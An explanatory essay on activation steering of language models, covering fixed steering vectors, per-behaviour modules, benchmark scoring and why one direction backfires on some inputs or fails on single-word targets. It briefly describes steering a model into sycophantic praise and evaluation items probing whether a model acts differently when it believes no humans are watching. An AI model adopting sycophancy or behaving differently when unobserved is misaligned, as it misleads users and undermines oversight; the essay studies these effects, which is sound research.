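# Fixed steering vectors and per-behaviour modules: why activation steering struggles with specific concepts and combined constraints

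## What is activation steering, and how is its success measured?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate results it computes as it processes a text. It doesn't change the user's prompt or the model's weights (the parameters learned in training), and its effect ends when someone switches it off. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less toxic, more or less sycophantic, more likely to refuse requests, or more formal in style.

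Fine-tuning and prompting are older ways to change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning retrains some or all of the weights, and prompting puts the request into words. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare the three methods spatially: fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Because steering leaves the weights frozen, one copy of a model can serve both a user who wants formal prose and one who doesn't. The strength of the edit is a number, so an engineer can increase it slightly, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt.

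Steering also needs little data and computing time. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) fit each behaviour on 144 short synthetic examples that cost less than a cent to generate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning the same small model took ten minutes on two, so making the vector used less than a quarter of the processor time, though both amounts are small.

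They also found that steering could add to the effect of a prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of answers that accept human correction was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for such answers, and 0.93 with both the prompt and the steering vector. For sycophancy, the vector added nothing to the prompt's effect. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and in the later AxBench tests a good prompt outperformed every steering method. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

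### The residual stream and the additive rule

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

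Since the layers themselves work by adding to the residual stream, an outsider can add something as well, and the later layers will compute on the sum. *Activation Addition*, the method of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), does just this. The rule fits on a line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer for one token, v is the steering vector, which is the same for every input, α is the strength, and h' is what the next layer receives. A negative α reverses the direction of the push. Panickssery and colleagues asked a small Llama 2 model about eating only dessert at all meals. With a sycophancy vector added at strength 2, the model's reply was that this was a great idea. At strength −2, the reply was a warning about sugar and a recommendation to eat a balanced diet.

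### Building a vector for formal writing

The simplest way to find v is subtraction. Activation Addition subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of its opposite, such as "love" and "hate". A single pair brings a lot of accident with it, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds. For the target "write formally", the procedure runs like this:

1. Write a set of questions, each with a formal answer and a casual answer of the same content.
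2. Run the model over every question and answer, and record the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position.
3. Average the recordings from the formal answers, and separately those from the casual ones.
4. Subtract the casual average from the formal average. The result is v.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. If the formal answers average (4, 2) and the casual ones average (1, 1), subtracting gives the difference-in-means vector v = (3, 1), which papers call DiffMean or CAA (contrastive activation addition). Steering a new activation h = (2, 0) at strength 2 adds 2v, giving (8, 2).

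With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same v as subtracting the two averages. Pairs are useful because they let researchers control how the texts differ. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and made the texts in each pair differ only in the answer letter, a single token, so that the topic of the question cancels out. Wu and colleagues matched their texts less strictly. GPT-4o mini wrote their positive examples, following instructions suited to the concept, while the model being steered wrote the negative examples, following a shared pool of instructions about text, code and mathematics. A vector fitted on those data can pick up differences in genre and authorship along with the concept.

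Three choices remain, and each affects the result. The first is the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, examples of refusal and compliance formed visibly separate clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9, so a vector taken from too early a layer would miss the behaviour.

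Researchers must choose which token positions to read activations from and which to add the steering vector to. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reads the last token of each example. Panickssery and colleagues read at the answer letter and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols, and fixes direction, layer, position and strength before looking at any test answer. It also compares each vector with random vectors of the same length, which is sensible because a large enough push in any direction changes the output.

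The vector must also be added at a suitable strength, since too little has no effect and too much degrades the text. Panickssery and colleagues had to cap their multipliers because larger ones made the writing worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers. Multipliers from different papers are not directly comparable, because the vectors are scaled differently. Wu and colleagues shrink v to length one and then scale it by the largest activation they have seen for the concept, whereas a raw difference of means keeps whatever length the examples gave it.

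### Why anyone expected a fixed vector to work

Formal emails and formal obituaries have little text in common. Using one vector to make both more formal assumes that models store each concept as a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If formality is also a direction, moving along it should make text on any subject more formal.

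In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including studies of sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and political leaning, but it is nearly impossible to refute. Success with one concept or model also does not guarantee success with another.

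Much also depends on how one defines the concept. In a model that plays the board game Othello, linear classifiers were 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling "mine" from "yours". Someone looking for a "black piece" direction would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

Steering needs more than the existence of a direction. Adding it has to change the behaviour. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as an inequality: the probability that an attribute is present must be higher after the addition than before. At the very end of the network, one can see why a fixed vector might deliver. In the standard simplified model, the score of a candidate next token y is the dot product of the final activation h with a vector γ(y) that belongs to that token. Add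 αv to h, and the score becomes

(h + αv)·γ(y) = h·γ(y) + α v·γ(y)

The second term does not contain h. A formality vector would give "therefore" the same bonus and "gonna" the same penalty after every prompt.

But steering is usually applied in the middle of the network, where the argument doesn't hold because many nonlinear layers follow. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical results cover only the last layer, though papers often apply them to other layers. Ostermann and colleagues make a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice. This is a reasonable assumption, but it relies on experiments for support.

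### Three ways to produce the edit

The v built above is a **fixed steering vector** for "write formally". It shifts the model's activations by the same amount in the same direction whether the model is writing a poem, a bug report or a letter of condolence. Some methods train v instead of computing it by subtraction, but v still doesn't change after training. Each new behaviour requires fitting a separate vector.

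A **per-behaviour module** replaces the constant with a small trained function f:

h' = h + f(h)

The edit can now depend on the current activation, so it might change an already formal sentence less than a casual one. To train f, an engineer collects formal responses and adjusts the function until the frozen model, with the edit in place, assigns them a high probability. The trained module controls only formality, so brevity requires new data and another round of training.

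A **text-conditioned model** takes the description of the behaviour as a second input:

h' = h + g(h, "write formally")

One network g is trained on many behaviours, each paired with a description in words. After training, the user changes only the description to get a different behaviour. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained such a network on descriptions of up to about 16,000 concepts. In principle, a user can ask it for the manner of a nineteenth-century solicitor without supplying any examples. Training the network takes much more compute, but it only has to be done once.

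### How AxBench keeps score

Comparing the three requires a common test, and most of the recent papers use AxBench. Its main set contains 500 concepts, each described briefly in English, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". The descriptions were originally machine-written labels for the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler components. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so one as general as "Write formally" would be unusual in the set.

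For each concept, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions unrelated to it. In one example, the instruction is to explain natural selection, and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". A judge model, GPT-4o mini, then gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: a concept rating for how well it incorporates the concept, an instruction rating for how closely it relates to the instruction, and a fluency rating for how well it reads. Wu and colleagues first tried a single combined question, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model can otherwise score points with fragments that are relevant but incomprehensible to humans.

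The score for a response is the harmonic mean of the concept rating C, the instruction rating I and the fluency rating F:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

A formal answer that stays on the subject but has some awkward phrasing might be rated 2, 2 and 1. Its score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If the steering is so strong that the prose becomes incomprehensible, the ratings are 2, 2 and 0, and the score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. The harmonic mean therefore gives no credit for expressing the concept more strongly if the text becomes incomprehensible. It also makes averages over many responses hard to interpret. A response with no 0 among its ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.75 means that some responses scored 0, but they could be a quarter of the responses (if the rest score 1) or half of them (if the rest score 1.5).

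The ratings are coarse. The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong answer on the right subject can earn a 2, and the score doesn't measure lost knowledge or reasoning ability. In the paper's appendix, a strongly steered passage about picnics and laughter also has odd ratings. It gets a 0 for concept and a 2 for instruction, though it never discusses natural selection. The previous example has the same three ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake.

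AxBench tries 14 steering strengths for each concept, picks the one that scores best on five of the ten instructions, and reports its score on the other five. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) notes that most earlier methods report their results this way. A user who wants a new behaviour would have to repeat that search or guess the strength.

AxBench compares steering methods with a carefully constructed prompting baseline. It gives a language model the concept and has it write a full steering prompt, optionally with examples, then places that prompt before the user's instruction. The prompt has no strength to tune, so only the steering methods benefit from the search over 14 settings.

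Tests of text-conditioned models distinguish between held-in concepts, which the method saw in training but with different instructions, and held-out concepts, which it never trained on. Sun and colleagues test on 500 of each. Of the methods in AxBench, only prompting can be tested on held-out concepts, because a fixed vector or module has to be fitted to a concept before it can be used. Held-out scores from different papers should be compared with care, because *Beyond Steering Vector* reports that the original list of held-out concepts is not public and that its own results use a new selection.

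### The claim about fixed vectors and modules

In *UniSteer* (May 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues argue that existing methods are hard to adapt to fine-grained concepts and to several constraints at once because they rely on fixed directions and task-specific modules. They say combining constraints is difficult because separately learned directions can interfere with one another. They propose a text-conditioned model that receives all the requirements in one description.

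Either half of this claim could be true without the other. If fixed vectors struggle with specific concepts, they should do worse as the target narrows from "write formally" to, say, "end with the words Yours faithfully". If they struggle with combined constraints, a vector for formality and a vector for brevity that each work alone should lose some of their effect when added together, and prompting the model to "write formally and briefly" should lose less.

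## Why does one fixed direction work on some inputs and backfire on others?

A steering vector can raise the average score for a behaviour while lowering the score on many individual inputs. Early papers mostly reported averages, which hide such cases. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately, and they say they were the first to do so.

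### Scoring each question on its own

They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of which a language model had written to probe the opinions and goals of other models. In one item, the model reads a statement about getting more done by working in secret and answers whether it would say such a thing. Option A is "No" and option B is "Yes". Answering "Yes" counts as evidence that the model believes no humans are watching it.

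For each dataset, Tan and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from 40 per cent of the questions, used a tenth to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. They did this on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The score for a question is

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. They computed m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If m rises from −1 at strength −1 to 1 at strength 1, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to produce.

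Every dataset had a wide spread of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. For some behaviours, such as accepting a new goal that is no more harmful than the old one, most slopes were close to a single positive value. In datasets with low typical steerability, such as one about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the slopes more often formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero.

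Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets of this kind. At strength 1, the vector lowered m on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst, where the vector was no better than chance at moving m the right way.

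These shares overstate how often a user would notice a failure. If m falls from 5 to 4.5, the question counts as a backfire, but the model still picks the same answer. The tests also cover only multiple-choice questions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple-choice scores generally agreed with behaviour in free text, but a shift in the score for one letter doesn't necessarily mean that the model would write a worse paragraph.

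### Answer letters and changed prompts

Some of the backfiring came from how the answer options were labelled. Tan and colleagues had randomised the order of the options, so that A and B each stood for the target behaviour equally often. This should have kept the vector from encoding "say B" instead of the behaviour. Yet in many datasets the vector worked much better when the target answer had a particular letter. That letter was B for accepting a neutral change of goal, and A for one of the datasets on self-awareness. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", vectors generally worked better when the target answer was "Yes", though this too varied between datasets.

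Language models often prefer one answer letter regardless of the question. Adjusting the scores can correct for this preference, but that doesn't help here because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The letter and the word together explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so the answer format can't be the only cause.

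Tan and colleagues then took a vector fitted under an ordinary system prompt and tested it after adding a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", or its opposite, to the user's message. They also tested cases where the system prompt encouraged the behaviour and the user discouraged it, or the reverse.

Most vectors that worked under familiar prompts still worked when the prompts changed. The rank correlation between steerability under familiar and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the datasets kept exactly the same order. But steerability fell on average, particularly for Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't do by itself.

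Mostly the same datasets were hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under ordinary prompts. The models differ in size, architecture and training data, so a quirk of one model probably doesn't explain the difficulty. Either the datasets are flawed in ways that affect any model, or some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in any model. Tan and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and add that a dataset may treat several behaviours as one when a model represents them separately.

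### How the sign can change while the vector stays the same

A little calculus shows how one vector can have opposite effects. Let m(h) be the behaviour score as a function of the activation h at the layer where the engineer steers. For a small strength α,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α ∇m(h)·v

The gradient ∇m(h) points in the direction in which a small change to h raises the score fastest. Its dot product with v is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees, and negative beyond that. Since the layers after the edit are nonlinear, the gradient depends on h, so the same v can raise the score on one input and lower it on another.

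Suppose three inputs need pushes in the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), each of length one. The mean of these directions is (0.27, 0.2), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when rescaled to length one. The dot products of this steering vector with the three directions are +0.8, +1.0 and −0.8, so it helps the first two inputs and hurts the third as much as it helps the first. The average effect is +0.33, so the vector would look successful if a paper reported only averages.

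Increasing the strength worsens the result on the third input at the same rate as it improves the results on the others. Another fixed vector wouldn't solve the problem either, because any vector that helps the input needing (1, 0) must have a positive first coordinate, which hurts the input needing (−1, 0).

Answer letters can produce this conflict even at the end of the network, where each token's score is a dot product. The gradient of m is γ(A) − γ(B), the difference between the two letters' vectors, when A is the target answer, and the exact opposite when B is. If v contains a leftover preference for A, it therefore raises m on half of the questions and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. Balanced training data should cancel this preference, but the cancellation is exact only if the examples answered A and those answered B are mirror images. Imperfect cancellation may be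 how the letter bias survived randomisation, though Tan and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

The formula holds only for small pushes. With a large one, the gradient can change along the way, so an input may move in the right direction at first and then overshoot.

### Warning signs in the training activations

To predict before steering whether a vector will backfire, Braun and colleagues looked for signs in the activations used to build it. The vector is the average, over all training questions, of the difference between the activations for the two answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's 2025 master's thesis, gives the fuller account.

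One sign of whether a fixed direction will work is how closely the individual differences align with their mean. Braun measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Most differences pointed roughly along the steering vector in the datasets easiest to steer, but in the hardest they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it.

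The steering vector's length also reflects how much the differences vary in direction. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so their mean is shorter than a typical member. In the three-input example, each difference has length 1 and the mean has length 1/3, so the ratio of typical length to mean length is 3. Braun found ratios near 2 for the easiest datasets and above 4 for the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, a ratio of 2 would mean an average cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector, and a ratio of 4 would mean 0.25. Even in the easiest datasets, a typical difference would then be about 60 degrees from the steering vector.

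Braun's other sign of whether steering will work is how well the positive and negative activations separate. He projects every activation onto the line through the two groups' means, then divides the distance between the means by the typical spread around them. With means at 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 gives 4 and the groups barely overlap, while a spread of 2 gives 1 and they overlap heavily. A shift along the line that moves most points across the boundary when the spread is 0.5 would leave many on the wrong side when the spread is 2.

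Across the 36 datasets, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with a dataset's place in the steerability ranking, the average effect of the vector, and the share of questions on which it backfired. The spread of lengths within a dataset made no visible difference. This counts against the idea that a fixed vector fails because some inputs just need a longer one.

Braun also trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative activations, and they separated the two groups with little overlap even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is not good evidence that a good direction existed and averaging missed it, because he trained each classifier on 1,000 activations and measured the separation on the same 1,000. Activations in this model have about four thousand dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any two groups totalling 1,000 points,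 even if the labels are random. The measured separation was still lower for the datasets that were hard to steer, which is more informative.

### Can better training prompts fix the vector?

The original examples may have been bad at bringing out the behaviour. To test this, Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Some had the answer letter already filled in, as in the earlier work. Others began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or with five worked examples of it. The rest combined these elements.

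The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they performed about equally well. Depending on the kind of prompt, the vector backfired on 29 to 43 per cent of questions. A dataset that was hard to steer with one kind of vector was usually hard to steer with the others.

Braun concludes that the problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data can't fix it. But in his own results, whether steering backfires on a question also depends partly on how the vector was built. Although the seven vectors worked poorly on the same datasets, their effects on individual questions were much less consistent. The effects of vectors built from the five worked examples alone were even negatively correlated with those of many other vectors, so questions that responded well to one tended to respond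 badly to another.

Prompts with instructions also made the training differences agree far more with one another, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This suggests that agreement does not itself make steering reliable. Measuring agreement seems to help distinguish easy behaviours from hard ones, but raising it seems a poor way to improve a vector. However, the test questions all had the format of the original prompts, which may have put the new vectors at a disadvantage.

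Braun says that his correlations don't establish a cause. He suspects that agreement, separation and reliable steering all follow from whether the model has a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. He also measures a different quantity from the one the formula requires. He uses the difference between two activations, which shows how the model's state changes with the answer. The formula requires the gradient, which shows how the answer changes with the state. The two may often align, but neither work measures the gradient.

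### Does the direction change with the question?

Training differences can point in different directions because the instructions are worded inconsistently, or because the behaviour needs a different direction for each question. Better prompts can fix only the first problem. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate the two and test newer models on free text in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* "Rank-1" means all the edits lie along a single direction.

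For each of 20 concepts, such as hedging, humour or constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Combining them gives 500 differences per layer, which Robertson and colleagues scale to length one and compare at the last token of the prompt. They then take the average cosine similarity between differences that share a question and divide it by the average over all pairs:

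directional heterogeneity = average cosine within a question / average cosine over all pairs

If the agreement between differences is 0.6 within a question and 0.5 overall, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio near 1 means grouping by question makes no difference. A higher ratio means the instructions produce similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question.

They compared the ratio with the best utility found in a long search over layers and strengths. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the utility of a setting is the average of the two ratings. Concepts with higher ratios tended to have a lower best utility (correlation −0.46) and to need more trials to get close to it (correlation 0.44).

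A correlation of −0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation, so the ratio is a weak guide to any single concept. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p < 0.001 implies. With 20 concepts, a correlation of this size would give a p-value of about 0.04. The reported value fits 60 data points, from measuring the same 20 concepts on each of three models. Those points are not independent, because concepts that depend strongly on the question in one model tend to do so in the others.

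The ratio also doesn't show how strongly the differences agree. It is 1 whether they agree at 0.9 both within questions and overall or at only 0.1 in both cases, though a fixed vector would do far worse at 0.1. The ratio's range is also narrow, from 0.73 to 1.18 on Gemma 3 27B. It is below 1 for half of the concepts, which means that differences sharing a question agreed less than differences in general.

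A more direct analysis splits the variation in direction by its source. Averaged over concepts, layers and models, the question accounted for 42 per cent, the wording of the instructions for 16 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for the other 42 per cent. This result supports the geometric explanation better than the correlation does, because the question changes the direction much more than the wording does, and averaging over questions discards that variation.

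The two analyses don't always agree. In the split of the variation, humour and sycophancy consistently depend on context and moralising is consistently stable, but their ratios on Gemma 3 27B differ little (1.01, 0.97 and 0.95).

### A bad vector or a bad setting?

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful vector usually exists, and that the hard part is finding the right layer and strength. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all behaviours, as did Braun, so some of their vectors may have failed because they were applied at the wrong layer.

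Robertson and colleagues tested how much the choice of layer and strength matters by running an automated search with 50 trials per concept, over all layers and nine strengths. Many neighbouring settings worked well for some concepts, but for others a small change in layer or strength ruined the result. The best layer differed between concepts and tended to be one where the training differences agreed with each other at the end of the prompt. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the most agreement cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best utility hardly changed. The restriction did noticeable harm in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by nearly 11 points in the worst case.

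Tan and colleagues had considered this objection and searched all the layers again for their worst datasets. The best layer was almost always the one they had already chosen. The two findings can both be right, because the experiments differ. A model picks an answer letter at a single token, but it has to keep returning to the Golden Gate Bridge for a whole paragraph. Robertson and colleagues also average their vectors over whole responses. The fact that one layer suits every concept for answer letters is no reason to expect the same in free text.

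Robertson and colleagues also studied a different question from Tan and colleagues. Their search scores each setting by its average utility over 100 test questions, so a setting can score well while making some answers worse. They don't report how many answers moved the wrong way at the best setting, so their results don't show that a good search prevents backfiring. Utility is also a lenient measure, because a perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept gets 0 for the concept and 100 for coherence, for a utility of 50, whereas AxBench's harmonic mean would give it zero.

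Their prompting results suggest that the limit is specific to fixed vectors. On Gemma 3 27B, putting the instructions in the prompt scored 89.5 for the concept with the highest heterogeneity and 89.6 for the one with the lowest, so the model could evidently produce the behaviour in both cases. Steering with a single direction matched or beat prompting on concepts with low heterogeneity, but it remained well behind on those with high heterogeneity, even after a long search.

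### Manners are steadier than subjects

The ranking of the 20 concepts has a pattern that Robertson and colleagues don't discuss. The six with the highest heterogeneity on Gemma 3 27B all require particular content: references to books and news media, numbers, charts, darkness, economics and the Golden Gate Bridge. Five of the six with the lowest are ways of behaving: inventing facts, claiming human feelings, apathy, a professional tone and hedging. The sixth, constant talk of cryptography, is an exception, and references to the sea also score low.

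This may be because a manner of speaking attaches to any subject in much the same way. "It could be argued that" can introduce a claim about soup or tax. A chart has to show something, so the model must connect it to the question, and that connection differs each time. This is only a guess, based on 20 concepts with two clear exceptions, but it fits a result that Robertson and colleagues cite from Bas and Novak's *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2026), that abstract concepts are often easier to steer than highly specific ones.

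You can't reliably tell from a behaviour's name whether one vector will control it. Preferring a reward now to a larger one later sounds like a simple trait, but in tests by Tan and colleagues it was among the behaviours whose questions split into two clusters.

### Changing the direction or the dimensions

To remove some of the disagreement while keeping a fixed vector, Robertson and colleagues recommend scaling every difference to length one before averaging, so that a few very long ones don't dominate, and sorting inconsistent instructions into clusters first. The improvements were mostly on concepts with low heterogeneity. The averaging method made little difference where the direction rotated with the question.

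For those concepts, the obvious remedy is to let the direction depend on the input. *Steering Vector Fields* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) does this by replacing the constant v with a direction that varies with the current activation. In the three-input example, a perfect version would push each input in the correct direction for that input. A gate that changes only the strength could switch the vector off for the third input, but it could not change the vector's direction from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0).

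AUSteer (2026) starts from a different diagnosis, that the activations of a block (one layer of the network) mix helpful and harmful features. It therefore edits only selected dimensions and leaves the others alone. In the example, the inputs disagree about the first coordinate and never about the second, so one could drop the first and push along (0, 1). The effects of a push of length one would be:

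| Direction the input needs | Fixed vector (0.8, 0.6) | Second dimension only (0, 1) | Direction matched to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +0.8 | 0 | +1.0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Average | +0.33 | +0.20 | +1.0 |

Selecting dimensions prevents the backfire, but it reduces the average effect and doesn't help two of the three inputs. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile in a real model depends on whether the conflict is confined to a few dimensions. If it is spread over thousands, there may be no dimensions that are safe to select.

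The last column assumes that the method knows the right direction for every input. In practice, it has to learn these directions from examples, which Braun says risks two kinds of error. A constant vector is too simple to fit a behaviour whose direction rotates, no matter how much data an engineer collects. A flexible function can fit it, but with limited data it may also fit chance features of the training examples and choose the wrong direction on new inputs. Such a method can still backfire, and measuring how often requires counting the individual inputs it makes worse.

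## Does steering get worse as the target becomes more specific?

Fixed vectors control a general attitude and a manner of expression about equally well, but they mostly fail when the target is a particular word. The main evidence comes from SteerEval, a benchmark introduced in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026). SteerEval states each request at three levels of specificity, so it can measure what happens as a request for the same thing becomes stricter. AxBench can't measure this because it describes each concept in only one way.

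### From enthusiasm to "hooray"

A level 1 (L1) target is a general intent, such as high enthusiasm. The matching L2 target is a way to express that intent, such as celebratory emphasis, with the model giving energetic praise instead of neutral praise. At L3, the response must contain the word "hooray". In another example, the L1 target is redundancy, the L2 target is immediately paraphrasing oneself, and the L3 target is the marker "(i.e.,".

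The benchmark covers three domains (sentiment, personality and language features). Each domain has three levels with eight targets per level, for 72 targets in total. Every target has 70 questions for training, 5 for validation and 30 for testing. Each question comes with one answer that fits the target and one that does the opposite.

Language models wrote all of this, following two rules that affect the results. They reworded each question so that an ordinary answer would tend towards a different concept. If the target is pride, for example, a question about how you achieved your success becomes one about who helped you. They also kept the two answers in each pair under 100 tokens each and as similar as possible, so the answers for "hooray" might differ in little more than that word.

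The score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's three ratings, as in AxBench. The judge here is GPT-4.1 mini, and its ratings run from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 2, so the scores are not comparable with AxBench's.

Xu and colleagues tested three kinds of fixed vector. The first is the difference-in-means vector. The second comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third, RePS, which is trained to make the steered model favour answers that show the concept. Xu and colleagues applied all three at a single layer near the middle of the model and used the five validation questions to choose the strength.

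### One large drop

On Gemma 2 9B, the average score fell between L1 and L3 from 1.67 to 0.05 for PCA, from 2.76 to 0.07 for difference-in-means, and from 2.94 to 1.72 for RePS. Prompting stayed near 3.0 throughout. These averages include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, which Xu and colleagues built separately. Averaging their results over the same four domains for every model gives:

| Model | Method | L1 | L2 | L3 |
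|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| | Difference-in-means | 2.76 | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| | RePS | 2.94 | 2.52 | 1.72 |
| | Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No steering | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| | Difference-in-means | 2.50 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| | RePS | 2.55 | 2.41 | 0.81 |
| | Prompt without examples | 2.88 | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
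| | Difference-in-means | 2.38 | 2.44 | 0.16 |
| | RePS | 2.70 | 2.58 | 0.87 |
| | Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.17 | 2.80 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as targets become more specific, but nearly all of the loss comes at the last step. From L1 to L2, the difference-in-means score falls by 0.21 on Gemma, barely falls on Qwen, and rises slightly on Llama. Steering falls further behind prompting at L2, but on Gemma that is partly because prompting improves by 0.30.

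Some of the drop at L3 occurs because unsteered models already score higher at L1. Unsteered Gemma scores 1.15 at L1 because it often sounds enthusiastic anyway, but it almost never writes "hooray" unprompted. RePS improves on unsteered Gemma by 1.79 at L1 and 1.67 at L3, so its effect barely declines. On Qwen and Llama, its gain over no steering falls from about 1.75 to about 0.8. Difference-in-means does lose almost all its effect on Gemma, where its gain falls from 1.61 at L1 to 0.02 at L3.

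Xu and colleagues explain the pattern using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical mechanism that carries the procedure out. They suggest that finer targets require deeper processing. This doesn't fit the prompting results. If steering failed on "hooray" because the task inherently required deeper processing, we would expect prompts to have some trouble with it too, but on two of the three models prompts score higher at L3 than at L1.

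### Could any fixed vector place one word?

A fixed vector might fail because no fixed vector could steer the model to the target (a failure of form), or because a suitable vector exists but the training procedure finds a different one (a failure of estimation). Only a failure of form requires replacing fixed vectors with something more complicated.

One argument for a failure of form is that "hooray" needs to appear just once, but a fixed vector pushes equally hard at every token, even after the word has appeared. If the push gives "hooray" a 1 per cent chance at each of 100 positions, the word has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Raising the chance at each position to 3 per cent increases this to 95 per cent, but the response will then contain three hoorays on average.

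That calculation is too pessimistic, because where the word appears still depends on context under a constant push. At the last layer, the bonus for "hooray" is the same everywhere, but the model's own score for the word varies greatly. A bonus of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100. At the start of a cheerful sentence, where the odds might be 1 in 1,000, they rise to about even. In the middle of a phrase, where they might be 1 in a million, they rise only to about 1 in 900. The word would therefore mostly appear where it fits. The problem is that the bonus still applies after the word has appeared, and only the model's own tendency to avoid repetition counteracts it.

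So a failure of form should produce too many hoorays, or damaged text around them, but difference-in-means produced almost no hoorays. For 25 of the 32 L3 targets on Gemma, the search on the validation questions settled on strength 1, the lowest value it chose for any target. This is probably because the harmonic mean is zero whenever the word is missing, so if no strength produces the word, all strengths tie and the search returns the weakest. The L3 scores for difference-in-means therefore mostly measure a barely steered model, chosen after stronger settings had failed to help on five questions.

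A study of output formats in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) gives better evidence that position matters. Heyman and Vandeputte took responses that a model had written under a steering prompt, ran the model over them again without the prompt, and subtracted the activations to find the prompt's effect at each token. The effect was large at some tokens and very small at others, and steering at a constant strength cannot reproduce that variation.

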